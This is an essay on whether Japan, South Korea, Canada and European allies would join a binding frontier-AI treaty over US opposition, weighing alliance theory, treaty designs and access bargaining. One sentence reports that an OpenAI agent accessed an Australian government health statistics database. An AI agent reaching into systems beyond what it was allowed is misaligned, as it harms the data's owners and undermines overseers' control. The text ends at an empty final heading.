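# Would US allies join an AI treaty that Washington opposes? Japan, South Korea, Canada and Europe

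## The allies' reliance on the United States and what an AI treaty would ask of them

In September 2026 the United States and many of its closest allies took opposite public positions on international control of artificial intelligence (AI). On 22 September President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). On the same day the Dutch government published a call by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing and international oversight of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the German chancellor and the prime ministers of Canada, Spain and the Netherlands among the signatories.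 All four countries rely on American forces for part of their defence.

Japan, South Korea, Canada and most of Europe rely on the United States for both defence and advanced AI, so they would face a hard choice over an AI treaty that Washington opposed. As of early December 2026, nobody has opened a binding treaty on frontier AI for signature. The closest existing text, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, obliges its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it has no rules specific to frontier models. Any forecast of whether these allies would join against American wishes therefore has to rest on comparable cases: arms treaties that the United States stayed out of, its treatment of allies that opposed it on other matters, and the non-binding AI texts that these governments have already signed.

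### What Washington has rejected

When Trump rejected international regulation of AI, he said the United States would watch AI closely through its own Department of Justice, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). A day later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Kratsios had already told the Council in September 2025 that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert central control over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, so the 21 governments knew Washington's position when they signed.

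Yet *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that four days after Trump's speech, the two countries announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on AI for November. So the US government objects to multilateral bodies with authority over AI but accepts at least some agreements between states. How it would respond to a particular treaty is uncertain. It might tolerate one under which each member's own agency tests models and shares the results with other members, but it would almost certainly fight one with an international inspectorate.

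The president also does not speak for the whole American side. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, described the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading US developers, as on their way to ask the UN for "close to the opposite" of Trump's policy. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted even Xi Jinping's position with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". An ally that joined a treaty would be defying the president, but perhaps not the companies the treaty would regulate.

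### Two kinds of dependence

A treaty ally is a state with a formal mutual defence treaty with the United States. Canada and most European states have one through the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, which created NATO. South Korea signed its own in 1953 and Japan in 1960. None of the three treaties compels an American president to fight. Under Article 5 of the NATO treaty, members regard an armed attack on one as an attack on all, but each then takes "such action as it deems necessary". The Japanese and South Korean treaties commit each side to act in line with its own constitutional processes.

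Some of these allies, including Japan, South Korea, Canada and Germany, are also under the US nuclear umbrella, or extended deterrence, which is the US promise to deter attacks on an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. These umbrella states have no nuclear weapons and have pledged under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire any. Britain and France have their own, so they are treaty allies but not umbrella states. The United States declares that it would respond to a grave attack on an umbrella state as if it were an attack on itself. This deters potential attackers if they believe they risk American nuclear retaliation.

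The American promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons can be hard to believe, because a president would have to risk nuclear strikes on American cities to protect another country. Charles de Gaulle doubted that any president would trade New York for Paris, and France kept its own arsenal. The United States tries to make the promise believable by stationing troops in allied countries, keeping some nuclear bombs at European bases and consulting allied governments on nuclear planning. But the protection still depends largely on what adversaries and allies believe about American intentions, so a president can weaken it with a remark.

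Security dependence means reliance on US forces, weapons, intelligence and promises for a country's defence. Technology dependence means reliance on US-controlled chips, cloud services and AI models. The two would harm an ally in different ways, though people often conflate them. A doubtful defence promise may do no harm for decades and then prove disastrous within a week, while losing an AI service does some harm the same day. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounted that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. The shutdown did not arise from a treaty dispute, but allied users still lost access.

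Washington alone decides whether to defend Seoul, and it earns no revenue from doing so. Chips and AI models are sold by private companies, which lose customers when the government cuts off a market. An ally can also make do for a time with a weaker model from a domestic or European developer, whereas no other country can offer Japan a substitute for American protection. These differences make a threat to withhold technology easier to carry out in small steps and easier for an ally to withstand. A threat to withdraw military protection is much larger, but it is harder to believe that a president would carry it out over a dispute about software testing.

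### The fear of abandonment

The standard account of how such dependence shapes an ally's conduct is *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), by the political scientist Glenn Snyder. Snyder argued that every member of an alliance fears both abandonment and entrapment. Abandonment can mean that the protector goes over to the adversary, leaves the alliance, breaks an explicit commitment, or fails to give support in a crisis where the ally expected it. Entrapment means being dragged into a conflict over interests that the ally does not share, or shares only in part.

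An ally that backs its protector loudly on everything is less likely to be abandoned but more likely to be drawn into the protector's quarrels. Keeping its distance avoids those quarrels but gives the protector a reason to weaken its commitment. How closely an ally follows its protector depends mostly on how much it needs the alliance compared with the protector, how explicit the protector's commitment is, and how much the protector would lose if the ally fell. An ally fears abandonment more than entanglement when the commitment is vague and it needs the alliance more than its protector does.

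Applied to AI, the theory predicts that the most dependent allies will be the most careful not to cross Washington. But Snyder wrote about wars and confrontations with an adversary, so applying his theory to an AI treaty requires assuming that allied governments expect Washington to link AI regulation to defence. If they don't, the fear of abandonment should have little effect on their decisions. Much of the disagreement about what the allies will do is about whether they expect this link.

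Entrapment also has a rough counterpart here. On 23 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. Australia is a US treaty ally and signed the September call. Such a government has reason to worry about being harmed by accidents from an American technology race in which it has no say, and that worry gives it a reason to support a treaty.

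### What counts as defiance

Defiance, in the strict sense, means joining a treaty after Washington has clearly opposed it. Joining means ratifying or acceding, which makes the treaty legally binding on a state. Press coverage often treats several milder acts as defiance too, but their consequences differ a great deal.

An allied government can vote in the UN General Assembly for a resolution that opens treaty negotiations. The vote binds nobody and draws a diplomatic complaint. Abstaining carries less risk, because it disappoints the sponsors a little and gives Washington almost no reason to retaliate. Not voting has much the same effect. A leader who signs a declaration endorses an opinion, which can annoy an American president but changes no law.

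Signing a treaty creates a further, limited obligation. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but the treaty's own duties do not yet bind it. A government can stay at this stage indefinitely. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 1998 and never ratified it. Ratification brings heavier obligations, because the government must then write the treaty's duties into national law and enforce them against companies, some of them American.

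By this standard no ally has yet defied the United States on frontier AI, since there is nothing to ratify. The September call was a declaration, and the Finnish president's office had posted it on 21 September, a day before Trump spoke. The standard also excludes a government that ratifies after a later president has dropped the objection. Counting signatures on declarations as defiance would produce many examples, but they would show very little about what the same governments would do if the text had legal force.

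### Three kinds of agreement

What an ally would risk depends heavily on what the agreement contains. The proposals in circulation fall into three kinds.

**A declaration of principles** is a joint text on AI that is not legally binding. A recent example is the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which Canada, Finland, France, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed on 9 November. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Ten companies signed alongside the heads of government, which they could not do with a treaty. They included allied developers such as Cohere of Canada and Mistral AI of France, and the American firms OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The commitments are voluntary for all signatories and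 place no legal obligation on the allies' armed forces.

Washington uses declarations too. In June 2026 a US under secretary of state, Jacob Helberg, presented a "Declaration on AI Opportunity" that urged governments to treat AI as a source of growth rather than chiefly as something to restrict, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). An ally could sign both texts in the same year without breaking either, because declarations commit their signatories to little.

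**A testing treaty** would be a binding agreement that requires safety tests, incident reports and outside checks of frontier models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) outlines the main elements. Its signatories want mandatory testing before release, by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They ask UN members only to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards and verify compliance. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that constraints on frontier development and deployment can be verified, reported and independently audited.

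A treaty binds states, so each member would have to pass a law that applies to AI companies. An ally's developers would have to give evaluators access to their models and report accidents. This burden would be modest because few allied firms train frontier models. Allied armed forces would probably be exempt, since the September call puts the testing duty on companies, and governments usually exclude military systems from such rules.

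An AI treaty would mostly burden American firms that sell in the ally's market. If Canada ratified, a US developer could offer a new model to Canadian customers only after outside evaluators had examined it, and the model, the engineers and the records would mostly be in the United States. The developer could comply or keep the model out of Canada. It might welcome the rule. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly asked in September for independent evaluators to have complete access to frontier labs, as Roytburg reported. But Trump responded by claiming "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. If Washington forbade its firms to admit foreign evaluators, the ally would have to waive its own law or deny its citizens the best models.

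**A capability-limit treaty** would forbid building AI beyond a set level and might restrict trade with non-members. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. Some existing models exceed that ceiling. By the paper's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24.

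To enforce the ceiling, members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. They would also restrict some research, control exports of chips and chipmaking inputs, and pressure holdouts with sanctions and visa bans. An ally's own developers would have to stop training at the scale of those two models. Its data centres, including those that American cloud companies run on its soil, would have to admit monitors, although customers could keep using existing AI. Exempting armed forces would be much harder than under a testing treaty, because a forbidden training run is just as dangerous when a defence ministry carries it out.

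Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China would lead this coalition together and that nearly all other states would follow, so the allies would be joining at Washington's invitation rather than defying it. Without the two leaders, the design makes little sense as a way to stop dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. A pause by countries that lag behind both would not directly gain any time.

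A treaty without the United States would have to get its force from trade. Some allies make products that American developers need, such as Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chipmaking materials and South Korean memory chips. If the Netherlands ratified a version with export controls against non-members while the United States stayed out, it would have to stop selling chipmaking machines to factories in Arizona. Dutch intelligence services, which work closely with their American counterparts, would have to help find and count AI chips in American hands.

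## The case that the allies will stay out

The prediction that Japan, South Korea, Canada and most of Europe will stay out of an AI treaty that Washington opposes rests on five claims:

1. A state that relies on another for protection gives up some freedom of policy in return.
2. The United States treats leadership in AI as a source of national power, so it will object if allies join a treaty that restrains its developers.
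3. Allied governments therefore expect to pay a price for joining.
4. They would gain little, because most frontier models are American and a treaty without the United States would barely touch them.
5. So they sign texts that bind nobody and avoid those that do.

The claim about protection comes from alliance theory, which political scientists developed long before frontier models existed. The other claims come from AI policy writers, chiefly Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and researchers at Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute. They argue mostly from the allies' need for American chips and models and say little about troops or nuclear guarantees. They therefore do not supply the link between AI policy and defence that Snyder's theory also needs.

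### Autonomy in exchange for security

In *Alliances and Asymmetry* (1991), the political scientist James Morrow argued that many alliances are exchanges of unlike goods, whereas earlier theory held that states form alliances to combine their armies. Isao Miyaoka's *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model* quotes the definition that an alliance is asymmetric when "one ally gains security and the other autonomy". Security means a state's ability to preserve the arrangements it cares about, and autonomy means its freedom to pursue changes it wants. The weaker state gives the stronger one military bases, or some control over its foreign and domestic policies, in return for protection.

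Morrow analysed 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965, and argued that unequal ones tend to last longer. Two equal partners must renegotiate whenever one grows stronger or weaker. In an unequal alliance, the weak state gives up autonomy in return for protection, so changes in the size of its army hardly affect the bargain. On this account, an ally that stays out of an AI treaty at Washington's request is trading autonomy for protection, as weaker allies usually do.

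Miyaoka, of Keio University, tested the model on Japan and found that it fits imperfectly. Japan's military spending has risen since the 1960s, except in the 2000s, and its forces have taken on a steadily wider role alongside American ones. Yet the area of the US bases in Japan barely changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s, and Japan's payments towards the cost of US forces there mostly rose. Japan has therefore not regained autonomy as it has grown stronger, which suggests that the allies' current rearmament need not make them more willing to defy Washington. But Miyaoka notes that some scholars think South Korea's growing power might encourage it to reclaim autonomy.

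The model's main weakness here is that it predicts allies will make some concessions but not which ones. An ally that already hosts American troops may think it has conceded enough. Miyaoka points out that bases also protect the host country, since the Japanese government regards US forces as a tripwire that would draw the United States into a war. Staying out of an AI treaty would not make Japan safer unless Washington had threatened to weaken Japan's security for joining. Protected states also sometimes refuse their protector on matters it cares about a great deal. Canada and Germany stayed out of the 2003 invasion of Iraq and remained in NATO.

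### Why Washington would object

There is strong evidence that the present administration sees AI as national power. Trump told the General Assembly in September that AI would be "bigger than the industrial revolution" and that he would not stifle its growth, according to Xinhua. Revell (2026), in *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*, described a promise to make sure the United States wins the race to superintelligence. Borenstein reported that Trump also likened people who warn about AI to those who warned about climate change.

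In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Leicht saw no way that an American government would let another country dictate its AI policy, because domestic control of AI is a strategic priority, the issue is polarised, and standing up to foreigners over it wins easy support at home. Leicht doubted that even a Democratic administration would welcome European regulation of American AI companies. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) adds that the United States has no reason to accept international limits on its industry when it can regulate at home. The June shutdown of two American models fits this account, since Washington was willing to restrict its own companies when it made the decision itself.

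But some reasons for wanting to lead in AI make a government less likely to punish allies. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) distinguishes a race for military advantage from a race for economic dominance. In the military race, the great powers share their best models only with a trusted circle, so middle powers "must pick a patron". In the economic race, whoever sells the most AI wins, so cutting off customers would be self-defeating. Leicht thought the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 reflected the economic view. To the extent that Washington still holds this view, its wish to lead in AI is a reason not to withhold AI from Canada or Germany.

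### What allies expect to lose

Leicht argued in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* in March 2025 that a government that aspires to be an "AI middle power" does not want to fall out with Washington "lest they lose unfettered access to US compute and models". In January 2026, Leicht wrote that European governments were choosing their battles over technology more carefully because they had to fear outright retaliation.

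Chatham House also lists fear of an American backlash among the causes of the European Union's recent shift from AI safety towards competitiveness, along with pressure from industry and a wish not to stifle growth. It mentions only competitiveness when explaining why France and Germany lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act's requirements for the most general models. Britain promised to regulate AI and then concentrated on attracting American investment. These governments might have held back from strict rules even if Washington had been indifferent. A government that holds back for the sake of its own economy may change its mind when voters become frightened of AI, whatever the White House thinks.

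Washington has at least shown that it will link technology to unrelated matters. In an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Leicht cited the technology deal between Britain and the United States, which ran into difficulty in December 2025 when the Americans brought food safety standards into the negotiations. Raising food standards is a much milder step than putting a defence commitment in doubt. But the argument requires only that allied governments believe a penalty is likely, whether or not Washington's record of penalising allies supports that belief.

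### What a treaty without the United States would achieve

Leicht wrote in 2025, "Without the US, most international agreements would be a farce." An agreement on how companies develop frontier models needs the United States because most of those models are built there. An agreement on how people use the models also needs it, according to Leicht, because the United States controls much of the supply of computing power. Even Scher and colleagues center their draft on the United States and China.

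Allied regulators also have far fewer resources than the AI developers they oversee. Chatham House notes that the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, and that Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, less than the major developers spend in a week. Regulators mostly lack the computing power to test frontier models, so they depend on developers' own reports or on access that developers grant voluntarily.

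Even if the allies could overcome this by acting together, each would be tempted to let the others act without it. Leicht makes this point about a plan from two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, in which middle powers would threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure to force the United States to stop. Washington would richly reward any member that defected, and the members would have no safe way to back down. Milder plans have the same problem to a lesser degree. If Canada's tests made models safer, people everywhere would benefit, but only Canada would face the American reaction.

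The weakest part of the claim that allies would gain little is the assumption that they cannot influence American firms through access rules and market size. If a market is too valuable to leave and making a separate product for it is impractical, its entry rules change how a company develops its models everywhere. This is the "Brussels effect", and Leicht accepts that it worked for the EU's data protection law. Chatham House reports that most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's requirements. So American developers have already accepted some foreign rules.

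Leicht replies that this method works best while politicians are not paying attention. Now that they are, a developer that finds a rule too annoying can ask the administration to step in, so Leicht thinks serious enforcement of the AI Act is unrealistic. The prediction is reasonable, but Leicht made it before August 2026, when the European Commission's power to fine the makers of general-purpose models began.

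An ally's leverage also depends on its size and on the treaty. American companies would be reluctant to give up the EU market of some 450 million people, but they might delay releasing a new model in Canada, which has about 40 million. Allies have more leverage under a testing treaty, which they can enforce in their own markets, than under a capability-limit treaty. Leicht expects middle powers to suffer some of the earliest and worst harm from AI misuse, and concludes that they should invest in defences. The incident reports shared under a testing treaty could be one such defence.

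### Signing what does not bind

Chatham House observes that most existing efforts to govern AI stop at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint, and that few try to constrain the development of frontier models. The September call for oversight and the November declaration in Paris fit this pattern, as people who expect the allies to stay out would have predicted. They can also point to the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, which the states under the US nuclear umbrella refused to join.

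The pattern is weak evidence about motives, however, because no government has ever had a binding frontier treaty to refuse. The texts may be soft for reasons other than fear of Washington. Leicht's explanation is that treaties take years to negotiate while governments' views of AI change within months. The EU AI Act began as technical legislation on a marginal subject and almost failed once AI became politically important, because heads of government reopened compromises that their officials had settled. Allies could find a binding treaty just as hard to agree on if the United States were neutral.

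Both Leicht and Chatham House expect this to change after a crisis. Leicht's model is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which ended an arms race once Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. Chatham House cites the Chernobyl disaster, which led to international rules on nuclear safety. They expect a broad treaty drafted in advance to fail, but think a narrow one might succeed after a crisis. Neither argues that the allies would then sign over American objections, and a crisis might well change Washington's mind first.

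### Bargaining for access

The same writers also recommend that allies stop trying to write rules for American AI and bargain for access to it instead. Leicht and Ball (2026) say in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. (Dean Ball helped draft the AI Action Plan.) In a related plan, the research organisation Forethought advises middle powers to keep as much economic and military leverage as they can and to insist on the same commercial terms as US companies.

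Leicht's main proposal is that allies trade data centres for access to American models. American developers are short of the computing power they need to run their models for customers. An allied government would help them build data centres quickly on its territory, and in return the developers would guarantee that any model on sale in the United States would also be on sale in that country. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a country able to offer a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years could probably get such a deal.

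Leicht thinks the contract should be with the company, because Washington can go back on a deal whenever an ally displeases it over something else. A developer that had promised access in writing and invested in the ally's data centres would also have a reason to lobby against export restrictions. But companies also back out of deals. Leicht's own examples include OpenAI, which withdrew from its part of the British project, citing copyright rules and energy prices, and partly withdrew from a data centre in Norway that Microsoft then took over. When Leicht gave the interview in June 2026, no country had secured guaranteed access in this way.

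A guarantee of equal access would not have helped during the June shutdown either, since Americans lost the models too. Leicht accepts this and presents the guarantee as insurance against falling behind economically. Only selected organisations may use the most sensitive models, and Leicht expects that allied firms would have to meet American security standards to do so, including limits on their ties to China. An ally that bargains for access would therefore still give up autonomy, much as Morrow described. Leicht says allies could protect themselves completely only by building their own frontier model, which would cost about $500 billion over four years and which no finance ministry is likely to approve.

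Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats alignment with one superpower as a reasonable strategy. An aligned state commits to the American or Chinese AI ecosystem in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. The paper's example is the United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in Stargate, a huge American data-centre project. According to the paper, the Emirates used their capital and energy to win access to advanced models and became "a valued partner, not a vassal state". Leicht is less impressed, and told 80,000 Hours that the Emirates "couldn't ask for much" because getting permission to import the chips was hard enough.

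The Emirates are an awkward model for Canada or Germany because they have no mutual defence treaty with the United States and no elected parliament that might demand AI rules. Chatham House also warns that a state that aligns with a superpower may have to adopt its regulations and values, and relies on it remaining willing to supply them. The institute's three other strategies are specialising in part of the supply chain, hedging between suppliers (its example is Japan), and pooling resources with other states. It says pooling reduces the risk that a superpower can isolate or coerce any one member, which is also an argument for joining a treaty as a group.

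An ally could in principle both host American data centres and ratify a testing treaty. Leicht thinks the two compete, because a country has limited leverage over the United States and regulation would use up that leverage for the benefit of the whole world. The two could also conflict directly if, for example, Canada won a promise of simultaneous release and then required outside tests before sale, since its own law might delay the models it had bargained for. That conflict would mostly disappear if developers accepted the same tests everywhere, but OpenAI and Anthropic have so far endorsed this only in the voluntary Paris declaration.

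## The case that the allies will join

Two arguments support the prediction that Japan, South Korea, Canada and most of Europe would join an AI treaty against American wishes. The first is that allies defer to Washington only on matters that affect their defence, and AI safety rules do not. The second is that dependence on the United States gives allies a reason to join, because countries that cannot build frontier models gain most from rules on those that can. The second argument is much stronger because many allies no longer trust the United States completely, but the first could hold even if they did.

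### Selective defiance

Selective defiance means that an ally defers to its protector where a treaty touches the defence guarantee and follows its own judgement elsewhere. This fits Morrow's account of alliances as a trade of autonomy for protection, but limits the autonomy an ally gives up. South Korea owes Washington bases, joint planning and a good deal of diplomatic support, but not agreement about climate policy or software testing. If an AI treaty, like climate policy, falls outside the defence guarantee, South Korea can join it and keep its American troops.

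US allies have joined several treaties that Washington rejected. The countries under the US nuclear umbrella refused to join the nuclear ban treaty, but most of them joined the landmine treaty. The United States stayed out of both. President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001, and the European Union, Japan and Canada all ratified it the following year. The International Criminal Court is a harder test, because it can try American soldiers for crimes committed on a member's territory. The United States renounced its signature of the court's founding treaty in May 2002. South Korea ratified the treaty that November and Japan joined in 2007, and both still host American troops.

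The nuclear ban differs from the others because joining it would itself damage an ally's protection, even if the United States did not retaliate. Its members may not help or encourage anyone to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and an ally under the US nuclear umbrella relies on the United States making that threat. According to Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, Washington's rarely stated worry was the cohesion of NATO, "an explicitly nuclear alliance". Before the General Assembly voted in late 2016 on opening negotiations, Washington pressed NATO members to oppose the treaty.

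A testing treaty would not in itself weaken an ally's defence. If Germany required outside tests of commercial AI models, the American nuclear bombs stationed there would deter Russia as before. Washington would have to make a separate decision to punish Germany, and weakening Germany's defence would also weaken NATO.

Even joining a nuclear treaty that Washington opposes may not end an alliance. Davis Ellison argues in *At cross purposes* (2026) that New Zealand and the Philippines support the nuclear ban without undermining their obligations to the United States. But neither relies on American nuclear weapons as openly as Germany or Japan does. The United States had also already suspended its defence commitment to New Zealand in 1986, in a dispute over visits by nuclear-armed ships.

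Selective defiance can apply to AI only if AI falls outside defence, and the allies do not decide that alone. The US government already treats the best models as a security matter. The shutdown of two American models in June began with an export-control order, which governments normally use to keep weapons and sensitive technology from foreigners. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

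Brookings, a Washington think tank, also describes an attempt to make AI partnerships exclusive. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals and chips to models, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter was probably aimed at a Chinese-led AI organisation, but the draft does not name China, and Brookings notes that the wording could cover projects unconnected to Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

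Read literally, that wording would probably not cover a testing treaty, because Pax Silica is about supply chains, not safety tests. It would almost certainly cover a treaty limiting AI capabilities, because any administration would probably see the treaty's controls on chip exports as related to defence. Selective defiance therefore predicts that the allies would join some AI treaties and refuse others.

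The prediction can also become circular. If an analyst sorts treaties into "defence" and "other" after seeing which ones the allies joined, the pattern will fit every case. It is fairer to set the criterion in advance, for example by asking whether joining would in itself stop American forces from defending the ally as they now plan to. The nuclear ban meets that criterion, but the Kyoto Protocol and an AI testing treaty that exempts armed forces do not.

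Selective defiance explains only why allies could bear the consequences of joining, and they would also need a reason to join. When Canada announced its withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol in 2011, its environment minister complained that the treaty did not cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China. Opponents of an AI treaty without those two countries could make the same complaint.

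### Dependence as a reason to join

The allies' weakness in AI may give them a reason to join. Leicht doubts that treaties will work, but he said in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, the interview with 80,000 Hours, that countries without their own frontier models by default "capture all the risk" and get few of the benefits.

Rules on frontier developers would also place little burden on such countries, because American and Chinese companies would do most of the work of complying. Canadians would still share in the added safety. The United States would bear much more of the burden, so it is unsurprising that the two allied governments want different rules.

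The argument becomes much stronger if AI companies succeed in building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. A middle power, a state with significant economic and diplomatic influence that is not a superpower, could then side with one superpower and hope that it wins and behaves well. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this the "Vassal's Wager". To win the bet, the middle power needs its patron to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war. Even then, the middle power would have no recourse if the patron later violated its sovereignty. An ally that stays out of a treaty to please Washington is making something close to this bet.

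How worried an ally should be depends on how far AI advances. If progress levels off before AI can automate AI research, the future is harder to predict, and dependence on American models may resemble dependence on American aircraft, which allied governments have tolerated for decades. Allied ministers who expect this have much less reason to annoy the White House by joining the treaty.

The argument has a gap even for those who expect superintelligence. Dependent states gain from rules that bind the builders, but a treaty that Washington refuses to join does not bind Washington. It can affect American companies only through their sales in members' markets. To restrain development inside the United States, the members would have to persuade or coerce the American government.

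### A coalition that penalises outsiders

Alex Amadori and co-authors have drafted an agreement that could start without either superpower. Its members would press other countries to accept a system for verifying that nobody is building superintelligence. Amadori's team suggests using the monitoring rules that Scher and colleagues wrote.

Members would first put pressure on non-members by restricting exports of AI hardware and software to them and imports of their AI services. If a country continued dangerous AI research outside the verification system, members would tighten the export controls, then impose targeted sanctions and later broad embargoes, and finally cut the country off economically. They would agree in advance on the penalty for each kind of research and impose it together, so that no member faced retaliation alone. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as equivalent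 to an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The agreement would take effect only when its signatories had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. A government could therefore sign early without provoking a superpower while the group was too small to resist it. This partly answers the objection that each ally would rather let the others go first.

By rough figures, the allies could meet the economic threshold on their own, since the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada together produce more than a fifth of world output. But they have only about 735 million people, or 9% of the world's population, so India or several other populous countries would also have to join before the agreement came into force.

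Amadori has conceded one serious weakness. Washington could press members one at a time and, much as Leicht warned, reward those that left early. Amadori called this "a good point" that the first version had not addressed, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave. Governments with weaker motives would be easy to buy off, so Amadori thinks the coalition would hold only if its leaders truly believed that superintelligence threatened their countries' survival, through either human extinction or permanent domination by one superpower.

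Timing is also a problem, because a superpower that expects to reach superintelligence within a few years may accept almost any economic loss to get there first. Economic penalties would then work only if the coalition formed well before superintelligence seemed close.

States have sometimes overcome deep distrust to face a common danger. *The Coalition* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites Britain's alliance with the Soviet Union in 1941 and the wartime truce between China's Nationalists and Communists. But none of the essay's examples involves weaker states uniting against their own protector.

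Treaty allies are therefore unlikely to found such a coalition. Embargoing the country that defends them would be an extraordinary step, and claiming a right to attack its data centres would end the alliance. Selective defiance predicts that dependent states would refuse the kind of treaty that might give them real power over American AI. They could join a testing treaty with much less risk, but it would give them much less control.

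### Building an alternative

Some proposals would reduce what the allies stand to lose by defying Washington. Hours after Trump rejected international control of AI on 22 September, President Emmanuel Macron of France urged countries at the UN to pool their money and computing power to build an open-source frontier model that anyone could run and adapt. "I don't want anyone to become the vassal of one of the great powers," Macron said, according to Ya Libnan's *Macron urges world to ‘stand firm’* (2026). Haqqin.az's *Макрон бросает вызов Трампу* (2026) lists Macron's intended partners as European states, Canada, India, Brazil, Singapore, and countries in Africa and the Gulf. Japan and South Korea are not on the list.

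Macron also wants common rules. Global Issues' *Choose international order over ‘law of the jungle’, urges Macron* (2026) reported the complaint that most countries have no voice in the debate over regulation, which Macron said should not be left to the United States, China and a handful of companies. At the G7 summit of large democracies in June, he had asked for wider access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*. Within about three months, Macron had asked for American AI, an alternative to it and rules to govern it. These requests are compatible, but a government that still needs American AI has to be careful how hard it pushes for the alternative and the rules.

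A shared model would help an ally join a treaty by giving it a fallback if Washington cut off access. But the project fits some treaties badly. Training a frontier model would exceed the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and nobody can withdraw an open model once others have copied it. Countries that built a frontier model would also have less to gain from strict rules. Money is the more immediate obstacle, since Leicht estimates that the project would cost $500 billion over four years.

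Brookings proposes a more modest plan, accepting that no middle power can match the superpowers in every area of AI. It advises Europe, Japan and South Korea to build enough capacity of their own to avoid becoming subordinate to the countries they depend on. They would share the cost of major training runs, computing power and testing, concentrate on industry and critical infrastructure, and commit part of their public purchasing to the results. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, compared with the €10 billion of public money behind the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". Members would have a reason to stay because they would keep access to the shared facilities only while they kept contributing. Amadori's coalition would have to create that reason through penalties.

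Brookings does not propose a safety treaty, and it criticises Europe for relying too much on rules. "Regulation without independent capability is dependence management," it says. It expects Washington to react even to its cautious plan for joint purchasing, perhaps by attaching conditions to sales of advanced chips, tightening cloud contracts, imposing tariffs on national-security grounds, or using "security relationships to discourage participation". Leicht and Chatham House leave out this last link between AI policy and defence. If Washington would use security relationships against a joint purchasing scheme, it might well use them against a treaty.

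Forethought shares this fear of dependence, but it would have middle powers help the United States compete with China, in return for lasting access to frontier AI, rather than defy Washington. If the Americans refused, middle powers would still have the option of supplying chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. They would demand a pause in AI development only if the United States seemed to be heading for total dominance, and Forethought expects that the United States might refuse. Brookings warns against using chip supplies as leverage, because this would provoke the confrontation that the allies want to avoid. Writers who agree that dependence is dangerous disagree about whether the allies should cooperate more closely with Washington, threaten it or quietly prepare to manage without it.

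### What falling trust does

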